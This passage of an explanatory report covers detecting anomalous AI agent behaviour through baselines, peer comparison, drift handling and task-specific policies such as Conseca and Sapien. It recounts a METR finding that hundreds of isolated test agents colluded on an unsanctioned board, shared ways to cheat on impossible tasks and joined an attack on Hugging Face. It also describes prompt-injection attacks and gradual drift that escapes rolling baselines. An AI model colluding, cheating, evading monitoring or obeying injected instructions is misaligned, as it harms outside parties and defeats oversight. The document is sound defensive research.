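Here $\beta(p)$ is its behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the number and timing of its connections. $\iota(p)$ is identity, meaning which software it is and which remote services it contacts. Two programs $a$ and $b$ are *behavioural twins* if $\beta(a) = \beta(b)$ but $\iota(a) \neq \iota(b)$. For any detector $f$ that uses only behaviour, it follows that

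$$f(a) = f(b)$$

If $a$ is an AI agent and $b$ is an ordinary script, the detector must either miss $a$ or falsely flag $b$. Canale and Soulis rightly call this statement trivial, but it means that no amount of training data can solve the problem.

To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers built 12 synthetic agents, which contacted real services with invalid keys and ran harmless commands. They also prepared nine harmless workloads, three of which ran the same scripts as the agents but contacted services such as a software package index instead of a language model. The rest were mostly routine developer tasks, such as downloading a package. The researchers ran everything five times on one Windows laptop with ordinary user rights, and counted a detection if it occurred in most runs.

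| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Script interpreter with a web connection and a command shell | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Any program with a web connection and a command shell | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Agent Detector, which also identifies the remote service | 12 | 0 | 100% |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a package installation, while Agent Detector, the researchers' own tool, flagged none of them. The researchers acknowledge that the tool's perfect score makes it look better than it is. Two of the 12 agents turned up in only three of the five runs, and the researchers had corrected two of the tool's rules after seeing them fail on the same tests. When they repeated the tests with administrator rights, the tool found 11 agents. The 95% confidence interval for precision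 is 74% to 100% for the tool and 39% to 91% for the interpreter rule, so the benchmark is too small to rank them. The tool also missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediary missing from the tool's catalogue.

The behavioural rules were also simple. Canale and Soulis accept that a better rule might use timing, such as the delay between the end of a model's response and the next command. If real agents and real scripts differ in such details, a rule could use them to tell the two apart.

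Those detection rates measure how well programs can be identified as agents, not how well anyone can judge an agent's actions. The same logic applies to judging actions, though. If the company's log contains only the shared database account and the command, an export by the migration agent looks the same as one by a support agent, so the detector needs the agent's identity. If a single agent does both jobs, as in the original example, its identity doesn't help, and the detector needs the task. Identifying the remote service would distinguish an export to the supplier from one to a stranger, but it wouldn't distinguish Tuesday's export from Thursday's, because both went to the same address.

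The experiment also showed how an action can end up in the wrong agent's record. An AI coding agent was running the tests, and one test started a small server that provides tools to agents. Agent Detector attributed the server to the coding agent, which had indirectly started it. Canale and Soulis considered this correct for the machine but wrong for the experiment, so they changed the setup to break the link between the server and the coding agent. A company whose agents start other agents must also decide, when it builds its baselines, whether a helper agent's actions count towards the helper's record or the record of the agent that started it.

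A detector also has to record identities promptly. When a model provider used the same network addresses as unrelated services, Agent Detector could identify the provider for only about one to five minutes, until Windows discarded the looked-up name.

### Agents without a record

A new agent has no past sessions to compare its actions with, and some agents run for only one session. Card companies have a similar problem with new customers. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, explain that expected behaviour can be based on the account's own history or on similar accounts. First-time card users are usually cautious, so one who immediately makes many purchases should arouse suspicion, whereas customers who transfer a loan from another card tend to be less hesitant. An agent that replaces a retired one is more like the customer who transfers a loan, because it may do a full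 day's work on its first day.

Bolton and Hand had proposed *peer-group analysis* in 2001, which compares an account with others that should behave similarly. Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, applied it to real card transactions. Every midnight, their method summarises an account's last few days with the mean amount spent, the number of transactions and a measure of how varied the merchants were. If $y$ is the summary for one account, and $\mu$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance matrix of its peers' summaries, the account's distance from its peers is

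$$D = \sqrt{(y-\mu)^T C^{-1} (y-\mu)}$$

The covariance matrix describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The method flags the account if $D$ exceeds a threshold.

Suppose support agents average 20 customer lookups and 10 emails a day, with standard deviations of 5 and 2 and a correlation of 0.9. An agent with 25 lookups and 12 emails has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1 from the average. An agent with 25 lookups and 8 emails has a distance of about 4.5, though each of its counts is also only one standard deviation from the average. Its distance is larger because lookups and emails usually rise together, and this agent looked up more customers than usual but sent fewer emails.

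Sometimes the peers are known in advance, such as employees with the same job description. Otherwise, Weston and colleagues search for accounts that behaved similarly in the past. A new agent has no past behaviour to match, so its peers have to be chosen using facts available at launch, such as its design and tools. Some accounts have no good peers. The researchers check for this by measuring how closely the group follows the account over time, which also requires a history.

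Peers can also provide a starting estimate for an agent with few sessions. Instead of the Laplace correction's two imaginary sessions, a company could add $m$ imaginary sessions that contain exports at the peers' rate $r$. If $k$ of the agent's own $n$ sessions contain an export, the estimate is

$$P(\text{export}) = \frac{k + m r}{n + m}$$

With $m = 100$ and the support agents' rate of about 0.01%, an export in a new agent's first session scores 13.3 bits. An export by the Dublin copy, which has nine exports in 1,000 sessions, scores 6.9 bits, almost the same as from its own record alone. The detector should report how many of the sessions were the agent's own, so that a reviewer knows when the score depends mostly on other agents' records.

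Peer comparison relies on most of the peers being honest. Weston and colleagues warn about *masking*, where fraudulent peers make another fraudulent account look normal, and *swamping*, where they make an honest account look abnormal. To counter both, they keep only the 75% of each peer group that are closest to their own peers at the time. This may work well when fraud is rare.

### When most of the peers misbehave

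In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Roughly 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

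METR did not test a peer-group detector, so the following result is inferred from these counts. A detector that compared each agent with the others on the board would have given joining the attack a probability of 700 in 1,200, or 58%, and a surprisal of 0.8 bits, making it about as unremarkable as exporting the customer table during a migration. Staying out would have had a surprisal of 1.3 bits, so the detector would have ranked the agents that did not attack as more anomalous than those that did.

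The comparison could have been even more lopsided, because the 1,200 agents were not all active at once. METR describes the 700 as the vast majority of the agents using the board on the afternoon of 11 July.

Keeping only the most typical 75% of the peers would not have solved this. Even if the detector had removed only attackers, 400 of the remaining 900 agents, or 44%, would still have been attackers. It would more likely have removed agents that stayed out of the attack, since they differed from most of their peers. Removing 300 of those would have raised the attackers' share to 78%.

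Comparing the attackers with a wider group would have helped somewhat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, joining the attack had a probability of 3.5% and scores 4.8 bits; with 50,000, it scores 6.2 bits. The attackers would then have ranked above the other agents, but a threshold of 10 bits would have missed them in both cases. The detector could have used this wider group only if it had chosen peers by something fixed at launch, such as the test they belonged to. A search for agents with similar recent behaviour would have returned the agents on the message board again.

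The agents' own records would not have helped much either, because the agents were at most a few days old. Even telling them apart was difficult. METR's investigators thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a project phase, until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The name usually referred to the designated successor of the agent that had started the board.

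Comparing an agent with its peers is more reliable when the peers fail independently, which these agents did not. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, which gave them the same reason to cheat, and they exchanged ideas about how to do it. A better reference would be sessions that people had checked for misconduct and in which agents could not influence each other. An attack on an outside company should have no precedent in that record, however many of the current agents take part. Monitoring the group as a whole could also reveal the attack, because hundreds of agents turning to the same new target in one day is a collective anomaly, even if no agent stands out from the rest.

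## How past behaviour becomes a baseline and goes out of date

A detector builds its description of normal behaviour from earlier sessions, whichever ones it counts, so its judgement of a new session relies on that description still being true.

Most detectors follow an approach that Dorothy Denning set out in 1987 in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She described computer activity as *subjects* acting on *objects*. A subject is a user or a program acting for a user, and an object is a resource such as a file, a program or a device. A *profile* summarises how a subject normally acts on an object, and the system reports activity that departs from it. The company's support agent is a subject and the customer table is an object, so a profile might record how often the agent reads the table and how many rows it retrieves.

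*The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) describes a later system of this kind from the research institute SRI International. The system compared a user's last few hundred logged actions with that user's long-term profile, which it updated once a day. Much the same tests are now applied to AI agents.

### Building a baseline from logs

A company first chooses a *learning period*, a stretch of past activity to treat as normal. The simplest test lists every pair of agent and resource that occurs in this period and flags any later pair that isn't on the list. Microsoft Entra's alert for unfamiliar resources uses a similar idea.

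A first-time pair is weaker evidence of an anomaly when such pairs are common. If one support session in five includes a resource that the agent has never opened before, opening a new one scores only 2.3 bits. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ran a first-time test on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, and it fired 32,000 times a day. Legitimate users kept logging in to machines that were new to them, and the intruders' logins looked the same.

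Volumes need a different test, because an agent may read a familiar table far more than usual. The usual choice is the *z-score*, which measures how many standard deviations $\sigma$ a value $x$ lies from the mean $\mu$:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The support agents average 20 customer lookups a day with a standard deviation of 5, so a day with 35 lookups has a z-score of $(35-20)/5 = 3$, a common threshold for an alert. If daily lookups follow a bell curve, an agent will be that far from the mean, in either direction, on one day in 370. Denning used a weaker guarantee that holds for data of any shape. At most $1/z^2$ of values can lie that far from the mean, so a z-score of 3 allows up to one day in nine, or about 40 false alarms a year for each agent.

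Someone also has to choose which actions to count. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suggests counting outgoing emails and lookups across customers for a support agent, and code commits and executed commands for a coding agent.

The mean can depend on context too. In a simulated cloud company, Canale's system initially missed 39 bulk data movements, such as reads of whole tables. A test that computed a separate z-score for each user, table and hour of the day caught 29 of them without adding any false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts about the nightly backups and missed 12 of the 14 spikes in data replication. Canale added the hourly test after seeing which cases the system had missed, so the test may do less well on new cases.

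A detector can also learn the usual *transitions*, meaning how often each type of action follows another. If a support agent looks up a customer after 90% of the tickets it reads and exports a table after 0.01%, the two transitions have a surprisal of 0.15 and 13.3 bits. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learned transitions from the runs of coding agents and tested whether departures from them identify failed runs. A score combining five kinds of departure ranked a failed run above a successful one 75% of the time on one collection of runs and 65% on another. Using only the share of transitions that the learned model rejected, the figures fell to 56% and 41%, where guessing would give 50%. An unfamiliar sequence is therefore weak evidence that a run has failed, and the test didn't measure whether it is better evidence of misconduct.

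### How far back to look

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of measurements for each agent, including how often it uses each tool and how often it passes a case to a person. If an agent prepares a report on one day in every 30, a two-week period has a 47% chance of including that day, compared with 93% for four weeks. Even if the period includes that day, the baseline contains only one example, which is enough for a list of known pairs but not for measuring how much the volume varies from month to month.

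At the other extreme is grith, a security tool that scores an agent's calls and can hold or refuse them. According to its documentation page *Behavioural anomaly*, it compares each call with the last five minutes of the same session, looking for changes such as a type of operation becoming five times as frequent within 30 seconds. This check needs no record of earlier sessions, so it suits a new agent, and last month's habits don't affect the comparison. However, the page warns of false alarms when an agent legitimately switches from reading code to running tests. The check therefore adds only a small amount to a call's risk score and is not meant to block anything alone.

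The filter also stays inactive until a session reaches 200 calls, and many may never get there. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 runs of coding agents. On a shared set of 110 tasks, the recent OpenAI and Anthropic models they compared most closely averaged between 13 and 54 actions per run. Unless grith counts each action as several calls, typical runs of this kind would end before the baseline came into use.

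### The work changes

An agent's overall behaviour can change because it receives different assignments. If the company buys a competitor and migrations rise from 2% to 10% of sessions, the share of sessions with an export will rise from 1.21% to 6%, even though the agent handles each migration and support ticket as before. The new export rate would be about five times a single baseline for all sessions but would still match separate baselines for each task, which is another reason to condition on the task.

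AWS distinguishes *data drift*, a shift in the inputs, from *concept drift*, a change in the relationship between input and output. For example, if a company decides that its agents must check a customer's payment history before answering any question about an invoice, the same question will lead to different actions from then on. Conditioning on the task doesn't help with this kind of concept drift, because normal behaviour within the task has changed.

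A detector can remain usable despite such changes. When Canale added a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday to the simulated company, false alarms from a system that combined many weak signals rose from 30 to 35 a day.

### The agent changes

Upgrades can cause much larger shifts. Badertdinov and Golubev gave successive models the same tasks and the same *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools. GPT-5.4 took an average of 24.4 actions per run, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8. Settings matter too. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest level tested increased its average from 24.2 actions to 43.4.

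Counting actions would have missed other upgrades. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 47.2 actions and Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6. But Opus 4.6 made 7% of its file reads with a command that prints selected lines, while Opus 5 made 58% of its reads that way. A transition test trained on the older model might well flag the newer one's normal way of reading files as suspicious.

Upgrading an agent's model could make its ordinary behaviour look like snooping. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) gave agents access to records of their earlier work. GPT-5.4 consulted them 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 6.41 times, about 46 times as often, although both made roughly 13 or 14 calls per task to the system they were working on. If a company upgraded from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, a baseline set from the old model's number of lookups would trigger an alert on the first day.

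A company may not know that its model has changed unless it installed the new one itself. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can change a hosted model's weights or safety policies without changing the address customers use to reach it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a likely case. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs with a version of GPT-4o in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, with the same procedure and the same dated model name. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, but it infers this from one case, without confirmation from the provider.

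The company may be able to detect an unannounced change from the agent's behaviour if it compares several measurements at once. Badertdinov and Golubev compared pairs of models that used the same scaffold and solved nearly the same share of tasks. In 97% of the pairs, the models differed clearly on at least three of six measures, such as the number of actions and of test runs. When they split one agent's runs into two halves, the halves differed on three measures in only 0.8% of cases. The halves differed on at least one measure in 31% of cases, so a change in only one measure is weak evidence of a real change. However, a silent update may alter behaviour less than a switch to another model.

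### The learning period contains bad behaviour

A baseline includes everything that happened in the learning period as normal, even misconduct. The list of known pairs is the test most vulnerable to this. If an agent improperly opened the payroll table once during those weeks, the pair is on the list and the detector will never flag it.

Averages are more resistant, but one extreme day can still distort them. Suppose a support agent makes about 20 lookups a day during a 28-day learning period, except for one day when it copies the customer table by looking up 4,000 customers. That day raises the mean from 20 to 162 and the standard deviation from 5 to about 740. If the agent later copies 2,000 customers in a day, the z-score is 2.5, below the threshold of 3. With a clean baseline, it would have been 396. Using the median would help because a single day barely changes it, but not if the copying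 went on for most of the learning period.

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured how contamination affected 11 detectors, using sensor readings from a water-treatment test plant. They added readings taken during attacks to the supposedly normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of its size. Detectors that judge a case by its distance from its neighbours, or by how crowded its surroundings are, deteriorated most, which makes sense because a new attack then has old attacks as neighbours. Isolation forest and several other methods remained fairly stable. A detector's performance with clean data did not predict how well it withstood contamination. Ozbek and colleagues set the alert thresholds with clean, labelled data. A company that doesn't know its logs are contaminated wouldn't have such data, so its results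 could be worse.

*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) favours cleaning the data before training over making each detector more robust. It also warns that generating variations of existing records, a common way to enlarge a small data set, can multiply the contaminated ones. But cleaning is hard without knowing which sessions were bad. Removing whatever looks unusual would delete the company's first legitimate migration and keep an improper export that happened every day.

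### The baseline follows the agent

To keep up with legitimate changes, many detectors use a *rolling* baseline, which drops old data as new data arrives. But it can also adapt to changes that somebody should have noticed.

Suppose an agent reads an average of 1,000 customer records a week, with a standard deviation of 100, and the number then rises by 5% every week. The fixed baseline in the table keeps the original mean and standard deviation. The rolling baseline uses the mean of the previous four weeks and a standard deviation of 10% of that mean.

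| Week | Records read | z-score, fixed baseline | Rolling mean | z-score, rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1,340 | 3.4 | 1,188 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 1,796 | 8.0 | 1,592 | 1.3 |
| 26 | 3,556 | 25.6 | 3,152 | 1.3 |
| 52 | 12,643 | 116 | 11,208 | 1.3 |

With a threshold of 3, the fixed baseline raises an alert in week 6. The rolling baseline never raises one, even though after a year the agent reads more than 12 times as many records as at the start. Each week's figure is 12.8% above the mean of the previous four, so the z-score stays at 1.3 while the rise continues. Someone who can influence an agent's behaviour could exploit this by changing that behaviour slowly enough for the baseline to adjust.

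The fixed baseline can also raise false alarms. If the company's customer base is growing by 5% a week, the extra reading is legitimate, but the alerts will continue every week from week 6 onwards. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. Counting records read per ticket would remove this problem, because customer growth raises both numbers. An agent that reads more records for each ticket would still stand out.

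### Fast and slow updating

The length of the window determines which error is more likely. The next table applies the same threshold and 10% standard deviation to the gradual rise and to a permanent jump from 1,000 to 1,500 records a week.

| Baseline | Rise of 5% a week | Permanent jump of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the last 4 weeks | Never flagged | Flagged for 2 weeks |
| Mean of the last 12 weeks | Flagged from week 8 | Flagged for 4 weeks |
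| Fixed | Flagged from week 6 | Flagged every week |

A baseline that adapts in two weeks instead of four ends the false alarms sooner if the jump is legitimate, but if the jump is a breach, reviewers have only two weeks to act before the new level counts as normal. AWS recommends weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. The weekly windows limit false alarms, but misconduct by the changing agents also becomes part of their baseline sooner.

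Each day, NIDES multiplied its old counts by a decay factor instead of dropping them after a fixed period. Javitz and Valdes recommended a half-life of 30 days, which gives an action from $d$ days ago a weight of $2^{-d/30}$. This works well for a person whose habits change slowly, but after a model upgrade it produces an average that describes neither version. If a company with the same number of runs each day replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol, the expected number of actions per run would be 18.6 after 30 days, halfway between the old model's 24.4 and the new one's 12.8.

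Starting a new baseline for each version of the agent is cleaner. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a scheme for banks in which an inventory records each agent's model version and a fingerprint of its prompt. Software regularly checks with the provider which version is running. A change can automatically alter the agent's status, and only agents with the status "validated" can run. For the riskiest agents, the baseline needs at least 500 samples of the model's written reasoning. At 200 sessions a week, the Dublin copy of the support agent would need about two and a half weeks of live work to reach 500.

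A company can shorten that gap by running the old and new versions on the same stored requests before the upgrade. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple statistic for this:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, refusing or authorising an action, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of requests. If the versions choose different outcome types on 30 of 500 requests, $D$ is 6%, and a person can inspect those 30. The new version may be right in all of them. *RADE* acknowledges that the statistic misses changes within an outcome type, so two exports to different addresses would count as the same.

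Newly collected data can also mislead if it comes too soon after a change. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, agents averaged 10.7 rounds of tool use per task before a change in their environment, 12.7 on the first task it affected and 11.2 by the fourth. A baseline learned only from data collected just after the change would be too high.

To catch gradual changes, a company can keep a frozen baseline beside the rolling one. The rolling baseline detects sudden departures, and the frozen one shows how far behaviour has moved in total. When only the frozen one raises an alert, someone has to find out whether the cause is growth, an upgrade or misconduct. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a fixed reference for a related problem, where one language model grades another system's work and the grader itself may change. The grader regularly re-marks a fixed set of human-labelled items, so any shift in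 their marks must come from the grader. The same method could separate a changed agent from changed work. If the agent behaves as before on a fixed set of test tasks but differently in live sessions, the work or its surroundings have probably changed.

People can also decide what enters the baseline. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a tool that detects when an agent departs from its intended role, lets users mark each alert as true or false and adjusts its reference examples accordingly. Before adopting the new examples, it tests the old and new sets on the same 100 prompts, half of them deviations, though all 100 are synthetic. Confirmed labels prevent a detector from accepting misconduct because it has become common. But users only label what the detector flags, and the agent with the 5% weekly rise never triggered an alert under the rolling baseline, so nobody would have been asked to label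 its behaviour. To find such cases, reviewers would also have to check some sessions that raised no alert.

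## Judging an action against the assigned task

A reviewer can tell from the assignment, without seeing any earlier sessions, that Thursday's export is unrelated to the customer's question. A detector could use the assignment in the same way.

Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, an article on a vendor's survey, notes that a log can show an agent opened a file, while the agent's assignment helps explain whether it had a reason to. Nearly half of the survey's respondents said their organisation was not at all effective at establishing baselines for agents. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a paper on agents that use supercomputers, argues that agents should be monitored against the delegated task's boundary, not the user account's, because a hijacked agent can issue permitted commands with valid credentials.

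### Task type and task instance

The *task type* is a category, such as "migration" or "customer support", used to select past sessions for comparison. The *task instance* is the specific instruction the agent received, such as "find out why this invoice shows two charges". Given the instruction, a person or a model can judge whether an action serves the task even if the log contains no similar session. Siu and colleagues' conditions of task and action alignment apply to the task instance, though they assume a perfect judge.

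Suppose the agent reads a customer's payment history in 40% of support sessions, so this action scores 1.3 bits. Reading the history of a customer unrelated to the ticket also scores 1.3 bits, because the score depends only on the session type. Only the instruction shows that the agent opened the wrong record. In a company's first migration, the task type can't provide a score for an export because there are no earlier migrations to count, but the instruction clearly calls for one.

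### Where task types come from

The simplest source of information about an agent's task is a declared label. If agents receive their work through a ticket system, each ticket already has a category, although somebody may have picked the wrong one. Free-text requests have no such label, so software has to infer one.

One way to judge an action against its task is to cluster sessions by task. *TraceDance* (2026), a system for building agent tests from records of real use, did this with 20,000 sessions. A language model wrote a short phrase for each session's task, a second model turned the phrases into lists of numbers that are closer together for similar meanings, and an algorithm sorted these into 20 groups. The first model read the conversation, which is reasonable for an overview of what agents do but could be a mistake in a detector. A support session with a bulk export might get the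 phrase "data migration" because of the export, and the detector would then compare it with migrations instead of other support sessions.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by classifying only the user's request. A model sorts past requests into a few categories. It then assigns each new request to one of them before the agent starts, or to a fallback category if none fits.

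A single wrong task label can change whether an export is flagged. If a classifier labels Thursday's session as migration, the export scores 0.7 bits instead of 13.3 and raises no alert. If it labels Tuesday's session as support, the approved export scores 13.3 bits and raises a false alarm.

Even a low error rate matters when one type of session is rare. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of the company's 100,000 sessions, whatever their type. About 20 of the 2,000 migrations end up under support, and 12 of them contain an export. The support group already had ten exports, so a threshold of 10 bits now produces about 22 alerts, and more than half of them come from mislabelled migrations.

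Du and colleagues checked the category assignments for 100 tasks by hand and found that every model they tested had chosen suitable categories. Even with no errors in 100 tasks, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. Requests written for a benchmark may also be clearer than those of real users.

### How much the type adds to the instruction

RATION uses both the task type and the task instance, so its results give some idea of what each contributes. It uses past runs in a category to list the tools the agent may use and to set limits on total calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text the model processes. Each limit is by default the 95th percentile of past runs. A model extracts explicit constraints from the request itself, such as the only permitted recipient of an email.

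The researchers tested these parts on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. Without a defence, 53.7% of attacks succeeded. The constraints from the request reduced this to 9.1%, the category's tool list to 5.9%, and its numerical limits to 1.4%. When the researchers replaced the categories with a single record for each domain, such as shopping, 2.1% of attacks succeeded. The difference between 1.4% and 2.1% is within the margin of error.

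The constraints from the request therefore seem to account for most of the attacks that were stopped. The order of the test somewhat favours them, because they were applied first and the category's rules might have stopped some of the same attacks.

The fallback category is a weak point. It permits every tool and uses the highest limit from any other category, so an unfamiliar request gets the loosest statistical checks. The constraints from the request still apply, which is a good reason to use both kinds of check.

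### Conseca

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for each task before the agent starts and then checks every action against that policy. Conseca relies on the instruction alone and uses no record of past sessions.

It first collects *trusted context*, information that the developer considers safe from attackers. In the prototype, an assistant for Linux computers, this included the user's name, the date, email addresses, and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of emails or files. A language model then receives the request, the trusted context, the documentation of the agent's tools, and some example policies. It generates a policy that lists, for each tool, whether the agent may use it, what conditions the arguments must meet, and why. The developer can ask the user to approve the policy before work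 begins.

When the agent proposes an action, ordinary code compares it with the policy. This check uses no model, so text that the agent has read cannot change how the action is judged. If the action fails the check, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

In the paper's example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The policy forbids deleting email and permits sending it only from Alice, only to addresses at her workplace, and only with "urgent" in the subject. These rules are a crude translation of her request, since they would block a reply with the subject "Re: server down" but permit a message to any colleague if the subject contained "urgent".

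Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype five times on each of 20 tasks that required some judgement, such as backing up "important" files.

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked the inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column covers a planted email in which an employee asked for all messages about urgent security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded these messages even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had told it to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

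A contextual check should behave this way, but the security result is based on one planted email, and the researchers call their results preliminary. Conseca has since become an option in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, although a copy of the settings on Mintlify lists it as off by default.

### Sapien and the refund

Conseca checks each action separately. Tsai and Bagdasarian noted that this can miss harm that builds up, such as a flood of individually harmless emails. Separate checks are also too loose when nobody knows the right arguments at the start. To address this, they and two other researchers developed a system with *stateful* policies, in which later permissions depend on earlier calls.

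Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent her money last week. The agent needs one tool to list transactions and another to send money. A policy that permits both tools without further limits would let it send any amount to anyone. The policy writer can't restrict the recipient in advance, because the request doesn't name the person and the writer hasn't seen the transactions.

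Sapien's policy can instead refer to what the agent will find. In its notation, the policy might look like this:

```
list_transactions@t .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender_in_t),
           amount=PREDICATE(is_amount_in_t))
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@t` stores the result of the first call as `t`. Each predicate is a short piece of code that compares the proposed argument with last week's entries in `t`. Suppose the list shows that Maria sent 40 euros last week, and the agent makes these calls in order.

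| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send Maria 40 euros | Denied | The agent hasn't read the transactions yet |
| List transactions | Permitted | This is the first step |
| Send Maria 400 euros | Denied | No such amount came in last week |
| Send a stranger 40 euros | Denied | The stranger sent nothing last week |
| Send Maria 40 euros | Permitted | Both arguments match the record |
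| Send Maria 40 euros again | Denied | The policy contains only one payment |

None of these verdicts requires an earlier refund in the log. For Thursday's assignment, a similar policy could permit the agent to read the ticket, look up the named customer's invoice and reply to her. The export would fail because the policy has no step for it.

The predicates in the policy above test the recipient and the amount separately. If an attacker had sent the user one euro last week, the policy would therefore accept the attacker as the recipient and Maria's 40 euros as the amount. A safe policy would have to require that both come from the same transaction.

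Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, a set of states linked by permitted calls. A call can fit more than one path. If the user wants the agent to forward an invoice and answer a question from Bob, for example, the first inbox search could belong to either job. Sapien tracks both paths, along with the results stored on each. When the agent forwards a message, Sapien drops the path that no longer fits.

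### Attacks blocked and time lost

To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This test is stricter than planting instructions and counting how often the agent obeys, where a model that resists the instructions can make a weak policy look good. They replayed known attacks, had another model search for a permitted sequence that would work, and settled the remaining cases by hand.

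The evaluation used AgentDojo, with 97 short tasks and 949 combinations of task and attack, and Toolathlon, with 108 longer tasks. Toolathlon includes no attacks, so the evaluation added 212. The baseline for comparison was a model-generated list of permitted tools for each task, in the style of Conseca but without conditions on the tools' arguments.

| | No policy | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
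|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attacks blocked | 0% | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, attacks blocked | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| AgentDojo, mean time per task | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Toolathlon, mean time per task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The ranges cover four models, while the Toolathlon figures come from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the only one tested on the full set. The gap is wider on Toolathlon because its attacks misuse tools the task needs, which a list of tools cannot prevent. The comparison is slightly uneven because Sapien's policy writer, unlike the list's writer, gets a second call to correct its draft.

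Sapien only slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. Depending on the model, agents finished one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks with Sapien than without a policy. On a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without. The added time is a larger drawback. On AgentDojo, writing the policy took about two-thirds of the total time.

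Most of the successful attacks changed the content of something the agent was allowed to produce. In one Toolathlon task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants it to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The agent has to write that file, so a rule about tools and destinations doesn't stop the attack. Sapien can ask a model whether a text is faithful to its source, but in the test the attacker was assumed to be able to fool any such check.

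### Appropriate and frequent

A learned baseline describes what agents have done, whereas a policy of this kind specifies what an agent should do for one task, so the same behaviour can fit one but not the other.

| Behaviour | Learned baseline | Task-specific policy |
|---|---|---|
| Export during the company's first migration | Unexpected, or no basis for judgement | Permitted, because the task requires it |
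| Export in every support session since the spring, caused by a poisoned memory | Normal | Denied, because no ticket asks for it |
| 4,000 customer lookups for one invoice question | Highly unusual | Permitted if the policy leaves lookups unrestricted |

The third case is realistic because Sapien often leaves read-only tools unrestricted to avoid blocking legitimate exploration. Its verdicts are also binary, so a permitted action gets no score to show that it is unusual. RATION's numerical limits are one way to address this gap.

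*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) also enforces policies, but learns them from a trial period in which users give the agent only valid work. The system records which tool calls follow one another and blocks any path that didn't occur. It would therefore block even a legitimate first migration unless users had run one during the trial.

Tsai and Bagdasarian describe a Conseca policy as a model of good behaviour for the current context, drawn from a language model's general knowledge instead of labelled examples. They accept that learned detectors may work better on events that contain no natural language and follow predictable patterns, such as a program's requests to the operating system.

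A language model still judges what is appropriate, and if it misunderstands the task, there is no count of past sessions to correct it. It therefore makes sense to combine the policy with a baseline of past behaviour, and disagreements between them are informative. An export that the policy permits but that has no precedent in the baseline may be the first migration, or the policy may be too broad.

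### Why the policy writer sees only trusted input

A policy writer with more information would make fewer mistakes. In one AgentDojo task, the user's request mentioned the "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury", so a policy that required the longer name hindered the agent. Reading the database first would have prevented the error.

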